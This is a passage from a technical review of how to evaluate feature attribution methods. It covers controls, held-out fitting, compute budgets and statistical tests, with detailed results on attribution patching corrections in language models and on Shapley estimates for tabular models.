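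- The class depends on which shape appears, each in its own fixed place.
- The task is the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
- The shapes move and rotate.
- Both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

Each task came with three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all of the tasks, and a logistic regression on the first task. They then ran 16 attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and several SHAP estimators.

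They took the absolute values of the scores and used three metrics. Precision is the share of the top $k$ pixels that belong to the marked region, where $k$ is the size of the region. The earth mover's distance measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the region. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the region. (Scaling the scores changes none of the three.)

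No method was best in every setting, and the controls matched or beat various attribution methods in several. The Laplace filter was the best control. On smoothed noise, it beat nearly all the methods when the shapes moved or when both shapes appeared. The exceptions on the two-shape task were PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn typical patterns from the data. With the fully connected network and moving shapes, the filter had the best earth mover's score of all.

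The design probably explains the filter's success. Clark and colleagues blurred the background noise much more than the shapes, so the shapes had the sharpest edges and an edge detector could find them without any information about the classifier. They also advise caution about the moving shapes, which had to stand out strongly before the classifiers could learn the task. A classifier may also need only part of a shape to recognise it, while the reference marks the whole shape. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an attribution describes the model.

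Kavak and Wachinger found the same problem with photographs. Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, produced almost identical maps whichever class was being explained. Their highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78% and 84% of the images, although their faithfulness correlation was about zero.

A control can also make crude use of the model. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) covers graph neural networks, where an attribution scores the connections between nodes. Its simplest rule gives a connection 1 if strengthening it would raise the output and 0 otherwise. On simple models, this rule closely approximated GNNExplainer, a well-known method that runs an optimisation for every explanation.

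### Fitting corrections on separate data

An experimenter can apply label-free corrections to the test inputs directly. Fitted corrections need exact scores from outside the test.

How to separate the fitting data from the test data depends on how people will use the correction. If they will use it to correct explanations of new images, the experimenter should fit it on some images and test it on others. Splitting the pixels of each image between fitting and testing would reveal that image's own offset, which nobody would have for a new image. Closely related inputs belong on the same side of the split. Zhang and colleagues, for example, never put a pair of prompts on one side and its reversed version on the other.

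Some corrections use exact measurements of a few items from the test input itself, so those items no longer test the correction. If users would receive the exact values, the experimenter can count these items as correct, but every competing method should get the same measurement budget. Otherwise, it is simpler to leave the measured items out for all methods.

The number of fitted values also affects whether a comparison is fair. Using one shift for a thousand inputs means fitting one value, while shifting each input separately means fitting a thousand. In the earlier example, where one input's scores are all 3 too high and the other's are all 3 too low, a single shift cannot reduce the squared error, but separate shifts remove it entirely.

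The exact scores used to fit the correction should also come from items like those that will receive it. Zhang and colleagues fitted the shift to the components with the largest scores, which they had already measured for another purpose. In eight of nine settings, this produced a larger error than using no shift.

An oracle correction is fitted to the test's exact scores, which deliberately breaks the rule about separate data. If the new method beats the original with an oracle affine correction, no affine correction of the original could have beaten the new method on that metric. A loss is much less informative, because the new method did not use the exact scores. Giving the new method its own oracle correction makes the comparison even, although both results are then bounds on what correction can achieve. For Shapley values under squared error, however, the equal split matches the oracle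 shift without using exact scores, so losing to the equal split does count against the new method.

### Charging every method for its computation

The extra time a new method takes could be used for something else, often exact measurements. Suppose a new method takes half a second longer per input than the original and lowers the error from 1.00 to 0.65. In that half second, the experimenter could instead measure 50 of 1,000 components exactly. If the 50 components with the largest original scores account for 40% of the error, measuring them lowers it to 0.60, which beats the new method without any new theory. Zhang and colleagues' shift had to beat this baseline of measuring the top-scoring components exactly.

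Methods that require training or calibration have a cost before the first explanation. For $n$ inputs, the total is

$$C(n)=C_{\text{setup}}+n\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost per input. If a new method needs 500 seconds of training and 1 second per input, while the original with extra measurements takes 1.5 seconds per input, they cost the same at 1,000 inputs. Below that number, the original could afford more measurements. The comparison should therefore state how many inputs it assumes. Zhang and colleagues give projections for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts.

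Counting model calls is simpler than measuring time, but some calls take much longer than others. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that an exact measurement took 0.009 seconds, while a Hessian-vector product, which measures curvature in one direction, took 0.13 seconds, about 15 times as long. Batching may explain part of the difference, since they ran the measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

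Time is harder to measure than it seems. Nishankar and colleagues report 20.9 milliseconds for SmoothGrad and 31.9 for a plain gradient map, even though SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image. The amount of computation can hardly explain that order, so fixed costs or start-up effects may have distorted the figures. (Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image after another, took 11 seconds, a difference far too large for such effects.)

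*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a more careful timing procedure. It leaves out the time taken to load the model and data, runs one image as a warm-up, and waits for the graphics processor to finish before reading the clock. Each perturbation method uses the largest batch it can. The result is the average time per image when many images are processed, so someone who wants to know the wait for a single explanation would need the time for a batch of one.

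A results table can also obscure differences in how much computation each method uses. Kavak and Wachinger's best method averages over 16 random reference inputs, so it uses 16 times as many gradient calculations as most of the methods it outranks. Their separate tests are fairer. The comparison with generative models above used a single random reference input, and the 16-input version also beat a method that averages 16 curved paths, winning 40 of 48 tests and losing one.

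### How much of the gain a simple correction recovers

Two statistics summarise the comparison. Let $E_{\text{orig}}$, $E_{\text{simple}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ be the test errors of the original, the best simple correction of it, and the new method. The recovered share $R$ and the remaining advantage $A$ are

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{orig}}-E_{\text{simple}}}{E_{\text{orig}}-E_{\text{new}}},\qquad A=\frac{E_{\text{simple}}-E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{simple}}}.$$

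The recovered share is the part of the new method's gain that the simple correction also achieves. The remaining advantage is the percentage by which the new method's error is lower than the corrected original's. The following values assume an error of 1.00 for the original and 0.65 for the new method.

| Correction of the original | Error | Recovered share | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
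| Shift | 0.80 | 57% | 19% |
| Affine | 0.70 | 86% | 7% |

Comparing the new method only with the original would show a 35% reduction in error, but the affine correction achieves 30 of those 35 percentage points.

Both statistics are necessary because the recovered share doesn't measure the size of the gain. If the error were 1.00 for the original method, 0.99 after the simple correction and 0.98 for the new method, the recovered share would be 50%, but the new method would hardly be worth using. The share is also unstable when the gain is small. If the new method's error were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the share would fall to 33%. The share has no useful meaning if the new method is no better than the original. A share above 100% means that the simple correction had a lower error than the new method, so the remaining advantage is negative.

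The error measure affects the result. If the errors in the table are mean squared errors, taking square roots lowers the share recovered by the affine correction only from 86% to 84%, but halves the remaining advantage to 3.6%. Noise in the reference also makes the remaining advantage look smaller. If 0.40 of each squared error comes from a noisy reference, the true errors are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25. The recovered share is still 86%, because the noise cancels in the differences, but the true remaining advantage is 17%.

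The experimenter should choose the best simple correction on the fitting data, since choosing it on the test data gives the baseline a small unfair advantage. Both statistics should use errors averaged over all test inputs, because averaging a separate ratio for each input would let the inputs with almost no gain dominate the result.

### Testing the differences

The unit for a statistical test is the input, not the individual score. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 scores, but they come from the same picture and the same run of the model, so a hundred images provide a hundred observations.

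The test should also be paired. Some inputs are hard for every method, and subtracting one method's error from the other's on each input removes much of that variation. A paired bootstrap randomly resamples the test inputs with replacement, keeping the original sample size, then recomputes the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval, and the same draws can provide intervals for the recovered share and the remaining advantage. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 10,000 draws, with the same images in each draw for every method. For yes-or-no results such as the pointing game, it uses McNemar's test, which depends only on the images where one method succeeds and the other fails.

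The sign test is simpler still, because it only counts wins and losses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that it gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap when comparing language models on a set of questions. The two tests can disagree on attribution errors, though. A correction that helps slightly on 90 inputs but does serious damage on 10 would easily win the sign test while raising the average error.

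Testing many metrics and methods produces some significant results by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With this correction, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found no significant difference in two of seven comparisons between image methods. In another, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ but the effect size was only 0.039, so a tiny p-value does not mean that a difference is important.

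Zhang and colleagues planned 360 comparisons and used the stricter Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With their 20,000 bootstrap draws, only about 1.4 draws lie beyond each end of an adjusted interval, so one or two extreme draws determine each endpoint. More draws would make the intervals more stable.

A bootstrap over inputs estimates how the result might change with other inputs from the same task, but not with other tasks or models. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by the pointing game on eight image models and found an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings. They therefore also ran tests that treat each model as one observation. With only eight models, these tests can detect only large differences, and two of the 11 methods had to be at least 5.34 places apart in average rank. On one faithfulness metric, the p-value for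 any difference between methods rose from 0.011 to 0.055 after correction, and they call this result inconclusive.

A non-significant difference also doesn't show that a simple correction is as good as the new method. To support that claim, the confidence interval for the new method's remaining advantage must lie entirely below a margin chosen in advance, say 2%.

The experimenter should choose the metrics, corrections, tasks and budgets before seeing the test results. Choices that look minor can change which method scores best, as Picard and colleagues showed for the value that replaces deleted pixels. Analyses added after seeing the results are still useful if the paper labels them as post hoc. Zhang and colleagues chose three accuracy targets in advance and labeled a further comparison, at the accuracy their method happened to reach, as post hoc.

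Averages can hide increases in error, so the results should include the share of inputs and the list of tasks on which each correction raised the error. Zhang and colleagues mark significant harms and significant improvements in the same table. Checking individual inputs also helps detect software errors. The equal split cannot raise the squared error of Shapley estimates, so an increase on even one input indicates a bug or a wrong total.

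### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a general ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Each item also affects a comparison with shifted or scaled original scores.

| Checklist item | Why it matters for a shift or a scale |
|---|---|
| Model and the output to explain | A probability and the raw score behind it have different totals |
| Definition of a feature, and any processing of the scores for display | Taking absolute values or rescaling from 0 to 1 can hide an offset or a wrong size |
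| Reference input | It helps to set the required sum |
| Treatment of absent features | It determines the exact scores |
| Path or sampling design | It affects how far the scores miss the required sum |
| Properties that the method satisfies | If efficiency holds, the equal split changes nothing |
| Computation, random seeds and uncertainty | Equal budgets are impossible to check without them |
| Sanity checks with random weights or labels | Scores that barely change say little about what the model learned |
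| A faithfulness metric and a stability metric | Some metrics cannot register a shift or a scale |
| Known failure modes | Scaling to the required sum fails when scores nearly cancel |

Two filled-in examples suggest the checklist answers can be short. In the one for integrated gradients on an image classifier, the computation item takes one line, which gives the integration error with 200 steps as below 1%, measured against a run with 2,000 steps. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

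The checklist has no item for simple corrections. The most useful item to add would be publishing the original, new and exact scores for every test input, because readers could then compute any shift or scale and both statistics themselves.

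## Experiments on attribution patching in language models

The closest published test of a plain shift of attribution-patching scores is the October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. Their method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts of the same kind. The single-prompt version is itself a shift, because it adds the same number to every estimate it has not checked.

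### How the single-prompt method works

The main experiments score all the neurons in one layer. A layer of Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google, has 14,336 neurons, and Guided-AP measures 256 of them exactly:

1. Attribution patching gives every neuron an original score $a_i$.
2. The program ranks the neurons by the size of their scores, cuts the ranking into eight groups of 1,792, and draws eight neurons at random from each group. These 64 neurons form the pilot sample.
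3. It patches each pilot neuron to find its exact effect and takes the median of the 64 residuals, $\hat c$.
4. It spends the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores outside the pilot.
5. The 256 measured neurons get their exact effects, and the remaining 14,080 get $a_i+\hat c$.

The baseline measures the neurons with the largest scores, as many as the same running time allows, without a pilot. It leaves the other scores unchanged.

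The first theorem in the paper explains when the shift is worth its cost. Let $S$ be the neurons that Guided-AP measures, $U$ the ones it leaves unmeasured, and $V$ the ones that the baseline measures. Let $A_U(c)=\sum_{i\in U}|r_i-c|$ be the total error in $U$ after a shift of $c$, and $m$ the median residual in $U$. The baseline's total error minus Guided-AP's is then

$$\underbrace{A_U(0)-A_U(m)}_{\text{gain from the best shift}}-\underbrace{\bigl[A_U(\hat c)-A_U(m)\bigr]}_{\text{cost of estimating it}}-\underbrace{\Bigl[\sum_{i\in V}|r_i|-\sum_{i\in S}|r_i|\Bigr]}_{\text{value of displaced measurements}} .$$

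In an example with eight components, the residuals are 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, in order of score size, and the budget allows two measurements. The baseline measures the first two components and leaves a total error of 6. If Guided-AP draws the fifth component as its pilot, it has one measurement left, which it uses on the first. The pilot residual is 1, and adding 1 to the six unmeasured scores lowers their total error from 8 to 4. This is the best possible shift, so no error comes from estimating it. Measuring the fifth component instead of the second adds 2 to the error before the shift, so the net gain over the baseline is 2.

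A pilot with only one component is risky, though. If it had randomly selected the third component, whose residual is 2, the shift would have been too large and the total error would have been 7, worse than the baseline.

With 64 pilot neurons, bad luck of this kind hardly matters. On Gemma, the estimated shift achieved 96% to 97% of the improvement possible with the best common shift. For verb agreement, one of the three tasks, the published figures imply that the best shift would have removed about 21% of the baseline's error. Having to estimate the shift lowered this figure by 0.8 percentage points, and the displaced measurements lowered it by another 1.4. It rose by about 1 point because the baseline could fit slightly fewer measurements into the same time.

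### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues used three tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, completing a fact, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. They tested three layers in each of three models. They report results for 100 prompts per task on Gemma and between 10 and 56 on the two Qwen models. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error compared with the baseline at the same running time.

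| Model | Neurons per layer | Names | Facts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

On Gemma, the error was lower on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task, so the gain does not come from a few unusual prompts.

Patching one neuron barely changes the output, so rounding could distort the measured effect. To check this, the researchers recomputed the last step of the model in double precision. The same estimates kept an advantage of 10% to 23% on Gemma when scored against these more precise effects, but only 4% for verb agreement on Qwen3-14B. When the pilot measurements were also more precise, the advantage on Gemma was 16% to 25%. Rounding had made the estimated shift less accurate, but it had not created the offset.

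Plain attribution patching already had a small total error on a subset of 30 Gemma prompts per task, 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects, and Guided-AP lowered it to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Whether that improvement is worth two seconds per layer depends on the accuracy needed. Plain attribution patching met a 2% target on all three Gemma tasks. To meet a 1% target on the name task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while measuring the largest scores took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds. On verb agreement, measuring the largest scores met the 1% target with 32 measurements in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On facts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target.

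### Which parts of the method matter

The next table compares Guided-AP on Gemma with a shift fitted to the largest scores, using 256 measurements in every case. Errors are relative to measuring the largest scores and doing nothing else.

| Method | Names | Facts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scores measured, no shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest scores measured, their median residual added to the rest | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
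| Guided-AP | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The shift fitted to the largest scores almost doubled the error on two tasks. A researcher who tried only this version would have concluded that shifting does not work.

Another control shifted the scores without using measured residuals. It measured the largest scores, then subtracted the median original score from the others. The median is a plausible choice because most neurons do very little, so their typical score should be close to zero. The control's error was within 0.04 percentage points of the baseline's on every task, so the original scores alone are apparently not enough to estimate the offset.

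The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. With 64 pilot neurons on Gemma, it lowered the error by 17.3% on names, compared with 5.0% for the mean, and by 19.2% on verb agreement, compared with 10.4%. On facts the two were nearly equal (26.2% and 25.6%). Measuring absolute error favours the median, but the large gaps on names and verb agreement also suggest that a few extreme residuals pull the mean away from the typical residual.

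Drawing the pilot at random from the whole layer worked as well as drawing it from the eight groups, and a pilot of 16 achieved most of the gain of a pilot of 64.

At least three quarters of the residuals shared a sign in only 43% to 51% of the Gemma cases, where a case is one layer on one prompt. A shift can evidently help on average without such strong agreement.

### One scale for all the scores

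*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests the scaling baseline. It fits a single factor to the measured effects of a few interventions, multiplies all the attribution-patching scores by that factor, and uses the results to predict the effects of other interventions. It evaluates the predictions with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measured effects that they explain. It compares this baseline with orthogonal matching pursuit, which computes its scores from many forward measurements instead of a gradient.

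| Size of intervention | Original scores | Scaled scores | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Taking $1-R^2$ as the error, a single factor recovers 91% of the more compute-intensive method's gain for the smaller intervention and 94% for the larger one. That method's remaining advantage is about 5% for the smaller intervention and 22% for the larger one, so the forward measurements still help when the intervention is large. *Mechanistic Tomography* therefore treats the factor as a useful approximation and recommends a richer model when the error on held-out interventions stays too high.

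### A separate correction for each component

The many-prompt version of Guided-AP does more than shift the scores, because it corrects each attention head's average effect over a task by that head's own mean residual. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, choosing the heads with the largest scores on each prompt. Heads without a measurement kept their original averages. The table shows how the error changed on 100 new groups, relative to plain attribution patching.

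| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | +5% | +52% |
| Facts | −75% | −79% |
| Verb agreement | −19% | −25% |

The improvements on facts are much larger than any the shift produced on a single prompt, but the two results have different targets and baselines. The improvements on verb agreement were not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The paper doesn't test whether a single shift would have worked as well on facts, but its results show that a small share of the heads held most of the error. On Qwen3-8B, the method corrected 145 of 1,152 heads, and the total error fell to 25% of its original value. The other 1,007 heads kept their scores, so they accounted for at most 25% of the original error.

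Even an oracle shift could remove only about 34% of the error. The best shift is the median residual, and at least 576 heads have residuals at least that large with the same sign. At least 431 of those heads were left uncorrected by the method. All the uncorrected heads together have at most 25% of the original error, so the median is at most 0.06% of the original total. Shifting the 145 corrected heads by the median removes at most 9% of the total, and shifting the other heads removes at most their 25%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives 33%. On facts, the separate corrections must therefore contain information about individual heads, or at least about large and small scores.

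A common scale is harder to rule out. The measured heads had the largest scores, and if their errors were roughly proportional to those scores, a single factor would also have removed much of the error. Fitting that factor to the same 1,600 measurements would show how much.

The 52% increase in error on names probably comes from measuring heads only when their scores are large. Suppose a head's residual is 3 on the quarter of prompts where its score is large and −1 on the rest. Its average residual is 0, so its average score is already correct. But the program measures the head only on the first group, finds an average residual of 3, and adds 3 to the score. An alternative in the same paper avoids this selection by estimating curvature for every head on every calibration prompt. It lowered the error by about 8% on names and by 46% on facts, though the exact measurements lowered the error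 on facts more.

Calibration also takes time. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it makes up for this time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a study of 100 prompts, spending the same time on direct measurements was better in every setting.

### The second-order correction

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang calculate a correction for each component instead of sampling residuals. They add the curvature term of the residual, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, to the straight-line estimate.

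Earlier fixes used the curvature of the patched component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost unrelated to the component's curvature, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

The full Hessian $H$ is too large to compute, but the curvature term requires only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient's dot product with $\delta$ to give $H\delta$.

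The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. To limit this, the multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each. For example, if $M(a)=a^3$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 2, the true effect is 7. The linear estimate is 3, and the one-step corrected estimate is 6. Two half-steps give 2.25 and 4.5, for a total of 6.75. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, which matches the general $1/K^2$ bound on the error.

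The next table shows some of the results for attention heads. The error is the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of the exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
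| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On the names task, the correction removed most of the error in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for one curvature estimate. On the facts task, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Zhang and Wang did not compare their method with shifting or scaling the original scores, so part of these gains could come from correcting an error in size common to all the scores. In one example, though, the method does provide information about an individual component. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated words has an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, and the one-step correction raised it to 0.404 and 12th place. Scaling all the scores by the same factor could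 not have improved its rank.

Such cases seem to be rare. Over all the heads, the correction changed the rank correlation with the exact effects (Kendall's tau) from 0.568 to 0.567 on the GPT-2 name task and from 0.719 to 0.734 on Gemma-2-2B's facts. The correction mostly changes the sizes of the scores, so the missing comparison with scaled original scores matters more.

### Guided-AP against the second-order correction

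Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-9B, using 30 prompts per task. The errors below are percentages of the total size of the effects.

| Method | Names | Facts | Verb agreement | Seconds per layer, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 0.3 |
| Largest scores measured | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
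| Largest scores measured, the rest centred | 1.32 | 1.72 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 1.32 | 1.76 | 1.03 | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 2.7 |

Guided-AP was more accurate than the second-order methods on every task and at least seven times as fast. This does not show that a single median is a better correction than a detailed calculation of curvature, because the second-order methods corrected only 256 neurons and left the other 14,080 at their original scores, while Guided-AP changed every score.

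Measuring the largest scores exactly gave almost the same errors as correcting them with five steps. So nearly all the remaining error was in neurons that neither method corrected, and a perfect formula for the 256 chosen neurons would have done no better. The comparison is good evidence that a shift makes efficient use of limited compute, but it provides little evidence about which method is more accurate for a given neuron.

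A fairer test would also give the second-order scores their own pilot and shift. The results may also depend on the type of component. Zhang and Wang found that their correction lowered the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after their activation function, where the linear approximation was already accurate.

### Top-ten recall and circuits

A correction that differs between components can make thousands of small scores more accurate and still swap the components ranked tenth and eleventh, which changes the top ten. In one setting on Qwen3-8B, using the curvature estimates to decide which heads to measure lowered the error by 11%, but top-ten recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

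The single-prompt shift has even less influence on the top ten, because both Guided-AP and its baseline measure the largest scores exactly. Both will usually miss a neuron with a large effect but a tiny score, since even in Guided-AP such a neuron has only about a 0.4% chance of being in the pilot.

Many researchers want the scores in order to find a circuit, a small set of components or connections that carries out a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, test a circuit by patching everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. Faithfulness is

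$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer with only the circuit intact ($\mathcal C$), with everything patched ($\varnothing$), or with nothing patched ($\mathcal N$). They compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes. One summary is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards strong performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards a close match to the full model.

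Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching one component while the rest of the network responds normally, but this test patches many at once. If components $i$ and $j$ change together, the output also contains a term $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ describes how they interact. Neither a shift nor the second-order correction of single effects includes this term. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even exact single effects depend on the states of other components. They prove that this dependence is negligible if the model is close to linear between the original and patched activations.

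In GPT-2's name task, a main group of heads copies the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if those heads fail. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured an exact effect of 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups, so an attribution with no error would have ranked the backups first. Patching the main group does little damage because the backups compensate. In tests that prevented downstream components from compensating, the main group averaged 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

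*Slaying the Hydra* also compares rankings of attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. Each score in the table is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits and no extra credit for faithfulness above 1. Edge attribution patching is a variant that scores the connections between components.

| Scores | Ranked by size | Ranked by signed value |
|---|---|---|
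| Edge attribution patching | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Exact single effects | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Replacing the estimates with exact effects raised faithfulness by 0.06 or 0.07, while ranking by signed value instead of absolute value raised it by 0.09 or 0.10. The estimates ranked by signed value were slightly more faithful than the exact effects ranked by absolute value.

More accurate scores can still help. On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the multi-step correction did better than edge attribution patching and a version of integrated gradients on both summary measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, the name task on Gemma-2-2B, its average distance from the full model was 0.054, larger than the 0.045 for uncorrected edge attribution patching.

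Measuring overlap with the right components cannot replace this test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate overlap between two circuits did not predict faithfulness. But faithfulness can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made controlled changes to known circuits without changing their size, and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit behaved worse on held-out tests. On the name task, one type of these reversals had a rate of 33.9% when average activations replaced those of the components outside the circuit, and 3.9% when zeros replaced them.

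## Experiments on Shapley estimates, model outputs, training data and saliency maps

Published methods for Shapley values, classifier outputs and training data often include a shifting or scaling step. Few papers compare the full method with that step alone, but algebra can sometimes show how much the step could have achieved.

### Shapley estimates without access to the model

A rejected loan applicant usually cannot run the lender's model, and ordinary Shapley estimators require running it many times. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate Shapley values using only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Their estimator is a transformer trained on synthetic tables. For each table, they drew a random causal graph, generated data from it, trained a small neural network on the data and calculated that network's Shapley values. The transformer learned to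 predict these values from the inputs and the network's predictions.

The task has no unique answer. If two columns of a table are identical, a model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as one that uses only the second, but the two can have different Shapley values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for an average over the models that could plausibly have produced the predictions.

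Shapley values also vary in size from one table to another, so they standardised the training targets to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each table. The network's raw scores are in these standardised units. Three label-free steps convert them to the units of the predictions:

1. Subtract the average of all the scores in the dataset. The exact scores for one input sum to its prediction minus the average prediction, so over the whole dataset they sum to zero.
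2. Multiply every score by $\dfrac{\mathrm{SD}(\hat y)/\sqrt d}{\mathrm{SD}(a)}$, where $\hat y$ stands for the predictions, $a$ for the scores and $d$ for the number of features.
3. For each input, split the remaining efficiency gap equally among the features.

The first two steps combine into one affine correction for the whole dataset. The factor in step 2 assumes that the scores of different features are uncorrelated. Their variances then add up to the variance of the predictions, so a typical score has $1/d$ of that variance. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the predictions vary more than the sum of these variances, and the factor is too large.

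### Why the equal split lowered the correlation

Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested these steps on 950 synthetic datasets with 2 to 20 features and 50 to almost 10,000 rows, measuring the Pearson correlation with the reference Shapley values. On average, all three steps together did best, and the equal split alone did worse than no correction. The first two steps alone cannot change a Pearson correlation over the whole dataset.

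The equal split is guaranteed to lower the squared error of Shapley estimates, so its poor result may seem surprising. But the correlation covers many inputs, and each input receives a different shift. Suppose every raw score is $K$ times the exact score $\phi_{ij}$ of feature $j$ for input $i$. The correlation is then 1. If $T_i$ is the required sum for input $i$, the equal split changes the score to

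$$K\phi_{ij}+\frac{T_i-KT_i}{d}=K\Bigl(\phi_{ij}-\frac{T_i}{d}\Bigr)+\frac{T_i}{d}.$$

The average score for each input is now right, but the differences between its features' scores are still $K$ times too large. The scores now mix two scales, which lowers the correlation. The table below shows this for two inputs with two features each.

| Scores | First input | Second input | Squared error | Pearson correlation |
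|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw, ten times too large | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 16.2 | 1 |
| Raw with the equal split | 1.2, −0.8 | 0.8, −1.2 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| Raw with all three steps | 0.33, 0.07 | −0.07, −0.33 | 0.003 | 0.995 |

The equal split removes 80% of the squared error and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.61. Rescaling first avoids most of this drop in correlation, even though the factor is 0.126 rather than the correct 0.1, because the two features' scores rise and fall together.

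ExplainerPFN's raw scores probably have the same problem. Its training targets have a standard deviation of 1. But if the predictions are probabilities, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and typical Shapley values are even smaller.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich justify using Pearson correlation by its link to squared distance. When two lists have the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, their mean squared difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a higher correlation $\rho$ means a smaller error. The raw scores do not meet this condition, so correlation and squared error can disagree about the equal split.

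### A control that knows only the predictions

The equal-score control described earlier, which gives every feature of an input the score $T_i/d$, can reach a fairly high correlation on this test. Under the assumption in step 2, the correlation of these scores with the exact ones over the whole dataset is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)/d^2}{\bigl(\mathrm{SD}(T)/d\bigr)\bigl(\mathrm{SD}(T)/\sqrt d\bigr)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

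With four features, that value is 0.5. The next table compares it with the published correlations on 11 real datasets, where the explained model is a random forest. The last column is for TabPFN, a general-purpose network for tables, used as a surrogate that learned from ten exact explanations of the same forest.

| Dataset | Features | Control, in theory | ExplainerPFN | Surrogate with ten explanations |
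|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Contraception | 5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Annealing | 6 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| German credit | 7 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
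| Flags | 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

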